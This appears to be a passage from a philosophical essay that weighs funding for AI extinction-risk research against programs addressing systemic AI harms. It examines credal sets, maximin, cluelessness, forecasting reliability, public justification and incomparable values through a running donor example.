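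Averaging is more controversial when the guesses come from different people. Suppose one forecaster gives a one in three chance that developers lose control of an AI, and the same chance that governments respond too late. Another gives two in three for each. Both think the events are independent, so they put the chance of both happening at one in nine and four in nine, which average to about 28%. But the average chance of each event is one half, which would make the chance of both 25% if they were independent. Under the averaged forecast, each failure is therefore more likely if the other happens, which neither forecaster believes.

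Some philosophers take this as a reason to keep both opinions in a credal set. But the link makes sense for an outsider who doesn't know which forecaster to trust, because a loss of control would be evidence that the pessimist was right. The case for a credal set is stronger when the outsider can't say how much to trust each forecaster.

### What permissive rules allow

A donor with a credal set needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities in the set lead to different choices. In the donor's example, the research prevents 820 expected deaths if the extinction risk over the century is 0.01%, and 410,000 if it is 5%. The systemic program prevents the equivalent of 10,000 deaths in both cases.

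E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. (Levi adds conditions that depend on the person's values.) Maximality permits an option unless some alternative does better on every probability in the set. Both rules let the donor fund either program, because the systemic program does better when the risk is below 0.12% and the research does better when it is higher.

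E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose the donor could also split the money equally, at an administrative cost equivalent to 100 deaths. E-admissibility forbids splitting because, at every probability, one of the undivided gifts does better than the split. Maximality permits it because neither undivided gift does better than the split at every probability. The split beats the research by 5,310 to 820 if the risk is 0.01%, and beats the systemic program by 209,900 to 10,000 if the risk is 5%.

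A skeptic who says that systemic harms deserve priority means that people who put extinction first are making a mistake, which is a stronger claim than that funding the systemic program is permissible. Under either rule, the stronger claim follows only if the systemic program does better at every probability in the range, so the top of the range must be below p*. The ranking therefore still implies a limit on the probability of extinction, now on its upper bound.

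| Range for the extinction risk this century | Expected deaths the research prevents | What both rules permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.1% | 82 to 8,200 | only the systemic program |
| 0.01% to 5% | 820 to 410,000 | either |
| 0.2% to 5% | 16,400 to 410,000 | only the research |

This is harder to satisfy than the original limit. A skeptic with a single probability of 0.05% meets that limit, but a skeptic with a credal set must be able to rule out every probability above 0.12%. Emphasizing how little anyone knows widens the range, which makes the ranking harder to establish.

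The same holds for total importance. In the earlier surveillance example, the systemic harm was as bad as 100 million deaths, while a 0.01% to 5% probability of extinction implies between 820,000 and 410 million expected deaths. Someone with that range may call either problem more important. To insist that surveillance is more important, they would have to lower the top of the range below 1.2%.

Permissive rules weaken Mathers's inference from what people prioritize to what they believe. If a donor with a credal set funds the systemic program, an observer can conclude only that the bottom of the donor's range is no higher than 0.12%. The top could be 5% or 50%. The donor also isn't treating the two programs as equally good. If the programs were equally good, a slight improvement to the systemic program would require the donor to choose it, but even doubling that program's benefit to 20,000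 would leave either choice permissible.

Using a range of probabilities helps skeptics less if future generations count. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the research prevents ten million expected deaths even if the risk is only 0.01%, so both rules require the research. To avoid that result, skeptics would need a range whose bottom is no higher than one in ten million.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include low enough probabilities. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they imagine 10^14 future people, an AI risk of 0.001%, and $1 billion of spending that removes 0.001% of that risk. The spending would save an expected 10,000 lives, which happens to match the systemic program. They call these numbers unreasonable as a single estimate. They also think, with less confidence, that no reasonable credal set would include a probability that made AI work this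 unproductive.

Skeptics who want evidence to matter should start the range above zero, even if they consider the risk speculative. A range that extended down to zero would make the ranking permissible whatever anyone discovered. Suppose evidence appears that is 13 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A lower bound of 0.01% rises to 0.13%, and both rules then require the research, but a lower bound of zero stays at zero. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and some conclude that a range from zero to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief.

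### Judging by the worst case

Many people go further and avoid bets with unknown probabilities. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite.

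The maximin rule explains these choices. Someone following it finds each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities in the set, then picks the option for which that value is highest. They choose red, which has a one in three chance of winning, over blue, which could have none. They also choose "blue or yellow", which has a two in three chance, over "red or yellow", which could have as little as one in three.

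The verdict for the donor depends on whether the rule measures the difference the money makes or how well the world goes overall. The table shows both. The total loss is the expected deaths from extinction plus the systemic harm, equal to 10,000 deaths, that the systemic program would prevent.

| | Fund the systemic program | Fund extinction research |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made if the risk is 0.01% | 10,000 | 820 |
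| Difference made if the risk is 5% | 10,000 | 410,000 |
| Total loss if the risk is 0.01% | 820,000 | 829,180 |
| Total loss if the risk is 5% | 410,000,000 | 409,600,000 |

If only the difference counts, the research could prevent as few as 820 expected deaths, so the rule selects the systemic program. If the total counts, the worst case for both options is a 5% risk. At that risk, the research leaves the world better off by the equivalent of 400,000 deaths, so the rule selects the research.

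The results differ because extinction research works like insurance, doing the most good if the world is in the most danger. Greaves and MacAskill give a similar case with an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Someone who will win $100 if the next ball is red can make their total winnings certain by adding a bet of the same size on black, even though that bet is highly uncertain by itself.

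Few people care only about the worst case. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) describes a more moderate rule that takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected values. A donor who considers only the difference they make would have to give the lowest value at least 97.8% of the weight to prefer the systemic program. A donor who considers total outcomes would prefer the research even if they gave the lowest value as little as 2.2% of the weight. Dislike of unknown probabilities therefore supports the ranking only when it is nearly absolute and applies to the difference the donor makes.

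Caring about one's own contribution in this way is hard to defend as a means of doing good. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes two people who can each bet on a ball from one of two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 in unknown proportions. One person wins if the ball is black, the other if it is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more, say 10.5, with the unknown one. If both are sufficiently averse to ambiguity in the number of lives they save themselves, both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins if they use the same urn, so together they save 10 lives, when choosing the unknown urn would have guaranteed 10.5.

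AI donors could do the same. Suppose two donors favor different theories of how AI might become dangerous, and exactly one of the theories is correct. Each might avoid funding research that could turn out useless, even though if both gave, the right project would be certain to get funded.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that caring about the difference one makes may reflect a wish for a meaningful life, which is not the same as wanting the world to go well. They don't say that it is always wrong. The wish for a meaningful life may excuse a private donor, but it is a poor reason for a government, because citizens want to survive whether or not its policy made the difference.

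The difference a donation makes also depends on what would happen otherwise. *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that difference-making views privilege a default option. If the donor's billion is already going to extinction research, moving it to the systemic program would prevent anywhere from 9,180 more deaths to 400,000 fewer, in expectation. Leaving it there makes no difference, so the maximin rule now selects the research, even though neither program has changed.

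Even a donor who counts only the difference their gift makes may have reason to hedge. Buchak shows that splitting a gift can reduce ambiguity when the two charities' success depends on probabilities that constrain each other. Suppose the chance that AI is not normal technology is between 0.1% and 50%, and that extinction is 10% likely in that case. The overall risk of extinction is again 0.01% to 5%. If the systemic program works only when AI is normal, its benefit could be as low as 5,000. Moving $12 million of the $1 billion to extinction research would raise the worst case to about 9,900, if small sums remove a proportional share of the risk.

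### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have credal sets, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. The argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Someone offers you bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. You know in advance that both are coming, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about H in between. If your probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and the expected value of bet B ranges from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Permissive rules let you refuse each bet, so you may end up with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain by taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational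 person would refuse both.

Permissive rules can lead a donor into the same kind of mistake. If a donor has promised $1 billion to research that removes 0.1% of the extinction risk, both rules allow the donor to switch to the systemic program, and later to switch again to research that removes only 0.09%. The donor ends up with research that is a tenth less effective, whatever the risk of extinction.

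Elga considers stricter rules and rejects them too. Under one, people bet according to the midpoint of their range, which for H is 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to them. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact probability can't support an exact price either. This rule wouldn't help skeptics anyway, because the midpoint of 0.01% and 5% is far above the donor's limit.

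Other rules connect one choice with the next, for example by requiring anyone who has refused bet A to accept bet B. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same payoffs whether or not she refused bet A, so it seems odd that rationality should require her to accept it only if she refused bet A.

*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) acknowledges that the argument fails against one rule, maximin. A person who follows maximin can see that they would accept bet B after accepting bet A, because the two together guarantee $5, and that they would refuse bet B after refusing bet A and get nothing. They therefore accept both. But maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be awkward for skeptics who want more research on AI risk. It also puts extinction first in the donor's example,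 unless the donor counts only the difference their donation makes.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend permissive rules and argue that people with credal sets can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Bradley adds that even if every decision rule failed, this would not show that credal sets misdescribe what people should believe. Goods that nobody can rank against each other cause similar problems over a series of choices, and few people would conclude from this that all goods must be comparable.

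Comparing whole plans seems a good enough answer for a foundation. The foundation can reject any multi-year budget that does worse than another on every probability in the range, choose one of the rest, and keep to it. Elga's point about Sally still counts against this, since a later grant may be wrong only because of an earlier one. But foundations routinely accept such commitments, and the alternative is to make up a single probability.

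If Elga is right, the skeptic does need a single number, but it may differ from other people's, because Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities. A skeptic could then settle on 0.05% and a critic on 2%, and the original limit of 0.12% would apply to both.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

A donor may also be unsure whether a gift will do more good than harm in the long run. Even a shopping trip may change who meets whom, and so which people are born centuries later. Greaves calls uncertainty about such effects simple cluelessness. She thinks it is harmless because we have no reason to expect the effects to favor one choice over another, so they cancel out in expectation.

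Complex cluelessness is a more serious problem. It arises when there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and any way of weighing them seems arbitrary. Safety research might make AI less dangerous, or it might make AI easier to sell and so speed up a race between developers. If the effects in a credal set range from a 0.05% relative increase in extinction risk to a 0.1% relative decrease, then at a 5% risk the donor's research could cause 205,000 expected deaths or prevent 410,000. Neither permissive rule would require the donor to fund it, even if the only alternative were doing nothing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that, under maximality, this kind of uncertainty undermines many of the priorities effective altruists recommend.

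It also threatens the systemic program. If the extinction risk this century is 1%, raising it by one part in 8,200 would cause 10,000 expected deaths and cancel the program's whole benefit. If the risk is 5%, one part in 41,000 would be enough. If the risk is 1% and 10^14 future lives are at stake, one part in 100 million would be enough. Some systemic programs, such as one that promotes open AI models, could plausibly have an effect of this size. Greaves and colleagues make the same point about near-term causes in general. They think the effects of these causes on the further future are at least as ambiguous as those of efforts to prevent extinction.

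More recent work concerns possibilities that nobody has thought of. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without imagining how much good they could do by hastening the scientific revolution. We may be missing something just as important. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this unawareness makes the expected value of our actions so imprecise that concern for everyone's welfare gives us no basis for preferring one action to another.

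Greaves and MacAskill think ordinary expected value can handle the problem by including a catch-all possibility for everything we haven't considered. This keeps the calculation coherent, but it doesn't tell us what value to give the catch-all. A 2026 post on the same forum, with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, dismisses the worry on the ground that the argument from unawareness relies on credal sets. That reply is only as strong as Elga's argument against credal sets. Someone with a single probability would still have to choose a value for the catch-all, and could choose badly.

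Unawareness affects the two programs somewhat differently. Within a few years, the donor could count how many people the systemic program had freed from surveillance, but might never learn whether the research had reduced the risk of extinction. The direct benefits of systemic work are therefore better known than those of the research, but its side effects on the risk of extinction are not, and they could be larger than its direct benefits.

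To use cluelessness against extinction research alone, a skeptic would need a reason to ignore the systemic program's side effects. If the reason is that nobody can predict them, so they cancel out, the same applies to the unpredictable side effects of extinction research. That leaves the research's intended reduction in risk. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. If they are right, the effectiveness of the research is above zero, and the skeptic again faces an implied limit.

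## Refusing to compare expected values

A skeptic who holds a range of probabilities still multiplies each one by a death toll. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the multiplication itself, at least when governments do it. They think nobody can justify the probabilities, and that a state has no right to restrict people's freedom on such weak grounds. If they are right, Mathers's objection limits a number that policymakers shouldn't use.

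### The case against extinction forecasts

Stating a probability doesn't make it credible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a theory or a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction.

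Statisticians call a set of similar past events a reference class. Car insurers use past accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but could also count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

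Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power a human-level system would need. That estimate is based on guesses about the brain and doesn't cover whether people could control the system.

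Forecasts of extinction also depend on how people are expected to respond to the danger. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% may be assuming that companies and governments will work hard on safety, in which case the low figure is no reason to do less of that work. One can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, but AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and developers make their systems more controllable as part of their ordinary business.

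Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, AI risk estimates of 10%, 20% and higher became a concern for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. Some people who give such figures mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

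### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor base their doubts about track records on an example of two forecasters, F and G, who know every true probability. F reports each one accurately, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, G is wrong only about the rarest 1% of events.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The Brier rule uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Let ε be G's floor of 1%. For events rarer than ε, F's expected advantage per forecast is about ε/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε²/3 under the Brier rule. Only a fraction ε of all events are that rare, so over all events the advantage shrinks to

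ε²/4 = 0.000025 (logarithmic) and ε³/3 = 0.00000033 (Brier)

Luck affects the scores far more than F's advantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck typically moves the average of N scores by √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes detectable only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) under the logarithmic rule, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule. A fuller calculation gives about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic rule and two trillion under the Brier rule for a 95% chance that F scores higher.

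The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on the 99% of events where they agree, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if the organizers counted only those where G's forecast is 1%.

If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because there was a 95% chance that at least one event would happen if the forecasts were right. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

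But a test like this could only show that a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rare strikes, storms or coups, not whether the same forecaster exaggerates the chance of extinction. They illustrate this with a successful election forecaster who suddenly predicts an alien landing. The main problem is therefore the lack of a reference class, and the hundred million forecasts add little to it.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates will avoid the low end. In a note, they explain that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, while the median might better match what we call a true belief. But the mean is the right number for decisions based on expected value.

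### Replies from forecasters and other critics

Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asked how large the increase would be and what range they meant.

Hickman cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that numerical forecasts help. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was divided on whether Russia would invade. The invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because they favor forecasts that people can soon check.

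Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally makes a better case for numbers. Someone puts the existential risk from AI at about one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. If the person had called the risk "negligible" instead of giving numbers, nobody could have spotted the mistake.

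A more damaging objection is that if no reference class or theory supports a forecast of extinction, none supports the forecast that restrictions would make extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for the second forecast, such as the danger of relying on a few companies whose models share the same weaknesses, but people who expect extinction have reasons too. A consistent skeptic would say that nobody knows whether licensing raises or lowers the risk. That skeptic could oppose licensing without implying any limit on the probability of extinction, but couldn't oppose it on safety grounds.

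### Restricting freedom on disputed grounds

Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument would apply even to a fairly good forecast. They don't mind if someone predicts the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons, because others can ignore the prediction. But people must obey a law even if they reject the reasoning behind it, so Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Justification matters more when a policy imposes large burdens and some people bear much more of them than others. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would take something valuable from the companies and people who use them, to protect against a danger whose estimated size nobody can justify to them.

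Philosophers call this requirement public justification. Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked citizens who argue about basic political questions to rely on widely accepted beliefs, and on science only where it isn't controversial. Forecasts of extinction by AI don't currently meet that standard. The principle also has some influence in politics. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the scholars and advocates who opposed California's AI safety bill did so mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

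Skeptics can make this argument whatever the value of p. A skeptic could privately put the extinction risk at 10% over the century and still oppose a licensing law because other reasonable people put the risk near zero.

But people who fear AI can use the same principle. Someone who reasonably believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing their children could reject a legal system that lets companies build it. The principle favors the companies only if people may build what they like until the state justifies stopping them. Liberals usually make an exception for activities that endanger others, and the two sides disagree about whether AI development endangers others.

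Applied strictly, the principle would also require a government to tolerate a 10% risk, or 820 million expected deaths, until it had persuaded every reasonable doubter. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem willing to apply it that strictly. When they wrote their 2024 essay, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that if they agreed, they would support making a safe transition to such AI a global priority. They accepted 96% for the question as written, which asked about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but thought that exam results were weak evidence of AI's real abilities. So they lacked evidence, and they expected evidence to change what governments should do even if some people still disagreed.

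The argument also doesn't apply to the donor with $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision makers, and object only to using them in public policy. A foundation that ranks systemic harms above extinction therefore can't appeal to public justification to avoid the implied limit.

### Policies for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor propose two standards in place of cost-benefit analysis. Policies should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, and they should remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The first three of their four groups of resilience measures are meant to meet these standards whatever AI turns out to be, but the fourth, which includes open models, might not meet them.

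They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty directly. Researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, partly because the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Governments could require companies to report harmful incidents, and could fund joint studies by researchers who disagree about the risks. A government can adopt most of these proposals without choosing a value for p.

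However, the standard in the 2024 essay is one-sided, because it only requires policies to be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A flood barrier would fail this standard, because it is useless if floods never come. Any measure whose only benefit is to prevent extinction fails for the same reason, however likely extinction is. A government that is unsure about the risk should also ask which of its policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

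Some people on the other side make the opposite mistake. An essay published in January by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research center at Elon University, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and argues that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That is true, but if AI isn't going to cause extinction, a ban would give up the benefits of more powerful AI for nothing.

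### Robust decision making

Planners have a more even-handed method for people who can't agree on probabilities. In cost-benefit analysis, people usually have to agree on the assumptions before they rank the options. *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) describes robust decision making, which runs the analysis "backwards". Analysts start with a plan, test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. People who expect different futures may still agree on what to do.

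Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*. The port upgrades its container terminals every few decades. Protecting a terminal against extreme flooding during its next upgrade would add about 1% to the upgrade's cost, but doing so at another time would cost much more. The analysts tested this choice in 500 futures with different sea levels, storms, terminal lifetimes and tolerance for flooding. Protection cost more than it saved in 327 of them. In the other 173 it saved more than it cost, occasionally up to 20 times as much.

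Most of those 173 futures had three features in common. The sea rose quickly, reaching about two meters by 2100, the terminal stayed in use for more than 50 years, and storm surges became worse. Let P be the probability of that combination. Protection is worthwhile if

P × (average saving in those futures) ≥ (1 − P) × (average loss in all the others)

which the analysts found to be true when P is above about 7%. The average saving must therefore be about 13 times the average loss. This is the same calculation that doctors use to decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it.

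The analysts waited until this point to ask how likely the combination was. Two expert assessments implied a 14% to 16% chance of the rapid rise in sea level. For the combination to reach 7%, the chance of both a long-lived terminal and worse storms would have to be between 44% and 50%. But no terminal at the port had lasted more than 50 years, and there was little evidence for storms that bad. Lempert concluded that the port could reasonably leave the terminal unprotected.

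So the method can guide a decision without anyone endorsing a single probability of extreme flooding, but it still depends on judgments about probability. The averages behind the 7% give every future in a group the same weight, and Sriver and colleagues note that the threshold would be higher if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the rest. The port also had to judge whether the evidence put the probability above or below 7%. A skeptic who used this method for AI would calculate the implied limit before discussing the probability of extinction, and would then have to make the same judgment about that limit.

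The method's recommendation to the donor depends on the definition of "robust". By one of Lempert's two definitions, a robust choice does well enough in a wide range of futures. At $10 million per life, the donor's $1 billion must prevent at least 100 deaths to be worth spending. The systemic program, which prevents harm equal to 10,000 deaths, passes at any probability of extinction, while the research passes only if the risk over the century is above 0.0012%. This favors the skeptic, but if the risk is between 0.01% and 5%, both programs pass and the test doesn't rank them.

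By the other definition, a robust choice gives up some of the best possible result to depend less on any one assumption. Choosing the systemic program over the research leads to 400,000 more expected deaths if the risk turns out to be 5%, while choosing the research leads to about 9,200 more if the risk is 0.01%. A donor who wants to avoid large mistakes should therefore put at least some of the money into research.

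### Values that can't be ranked

A skeptic could accept a precise probability of extinction and still refuse to weigh survival against freedom or equality. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinetist. Someone may judge that neither career would be better for them. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but many people still wouldn't judge it better. This small-improvement argument shows that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better.

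Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks they can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". One of her arguments starts by comparing Mozart with a hopeless sculptor, who is clearly less creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

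Chang's argument is a problem for anyone who says extinction and surveillance can never be compared. Preventing certain extinction is obviously better than preventing one unlawful wiretap. If we add wiretaps one at a time, the comparison may become hard, but there is no obvious point at which it becomes meaningless.

A more plausible view is that values can be compared only roughly. Suppose the donor's systemic program would free 100,000 people from surveillance. If such freedom is worth a tenth of a life, the program does as much good as preventing 10,000 deaths, and the limit on the probability of extinction is 0.12%. A skeptic who can say only that freedom is worth between a hundredth and a half of a life gets two limits. If the probability of extinction is below about 0.012%, the systemic program is better at any value in that range. If it is above about 0.61%, the research is better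 at any of these values, and between the two limits neither is better.

Refusing to choose an exact value therefore makes funding the systemic program permissible at probabilities up to 0.61%, five times the original limit. But a skeptic who claims the systemic program is better must put the risk below 0.012%, a tenth of the original limit. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% gains nothing by refusing, because the research is then better at every value in the range.

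Economists say that someone has incomplete preferences if they neither rank two options nor regard them as equally good. Such a person's choices may reveal little about their beliefs. In a theory Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, people with vague beliefs keep what they have unless an alternative is better on every probability they consider reasonable. If one foundation began by funding privacy work and another by funding AI safety, each might continue to do so, even though they agree about the risk of extinction and about what matters. An observer who inferred from their grants that the first foundation assigns extinction a low probability and the second a high one would be wrong about at least one of them.

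Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how an observer can sometimes tell indecision from indifference. Someone who sometimes picks the privacy program and sometimes the safety program may seem to value them equally. If the observer then makes the privacy program slightly better, an indifferent person would always choose it, but an undecided person might still sometimes choose the safety program. This test can show that the person is undecided, but it can't give a probability of extinction.

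### Money pumps

Many decision theorists think incomplete preferences are irrational because they can lead to a sure loss, as they did for the donor who switched from extinction research to the systemic program and then to less effective research. A foundation that can't rank freedom against lives could likewise swap a privacy program that frees 110,000 people for a safety program, and then swap that for a privacy program that frees only 100,000. Philosophers call this a money pump because someone could charge a fee for each swap and keep repeating the process.

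One reply is that the foundation didn't have to make either swap. If it followed Bewley's rule, it would refuse the first, since the safety program isn't better than what it already has. The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that people who stick with what they have in this way can avoid such losses. A more flexible rule allows the first swap but forbids taking anything worse than an option the foundation has already given up.

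In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the argument by claiming that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Elga made the same point about Sally's second bet, and a foundation can again answer it by keeping to a multi-year plan.

If Gustafsson is right, the skeptic must choose some exchange rate between freedom and life, though the argument doesn't determine which. If freedom is valued at a tenth of a life, the limit is again 0.12%. If Gustafsson is wrong, the skeptic may leave the two programs unranked. A foundation could then stay with privacy without being irrational, but it could equally stay with AI safety.

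### What is left of the ranking

Calling systemic harms "far more important" than extinction compares the two. If nobody can weigh extinction against other harms, because its probability is unknowable or because the values are too different, then nobody can say that systemic harms matter more. Refusing all such comparisons answers Mathers, but it also means giving up the ranking.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic AI harms above extinction but refuse to compare expected values. These positions are compatible if the ranking applies only in a world where AI is normal technology and the refusal concerns how likely that world is. But then the ranking doesn't help a government that doesn't know which world it is in.

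A narrower claim about the use of force is still defensible. Under this claim, governments may restrict uses of AI that cause demonstrable harm, but may not restrict AI development to prevent extinction until they can give the public good reason to believe in the danger. The claim ranks laws rather than the problems they address, and it requires no estimate of the probability of extinction.

The claim has to apply to systemic harms as well. A ban on police software that has been shown to discriminate would pass easily. Rules for social media feeds might not, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the research on harm from social media as "inconclusive and contested". The tax on AI companies they suggest to support journalism and the arts might also fail, because taxes are compulsory and reasonable people disagree about whether the state should pay for newspapers. Rules that make developers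 disclose what they know about their models would probably pass, and they also help against extinction. So public justification favors some laws against systemic harms over licensing, but it doesn't give priority to systemic harms as a group.

Favoring robust policies doesn't put systemic harms first either. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic defenses are robust too, and they would help if someone used AI to design a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor list open models among the measures that could backfire, even though open models reduce a systemic harm, the concentration of power.

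The milder 2026 position of Kapoor and colleagues fits this better than the 2025 sentence. They want resilience to become central partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That is also a forecast, but people can check it every few months. The case for resilience would also remain strong for someone who put the risk of extinction at 10%.
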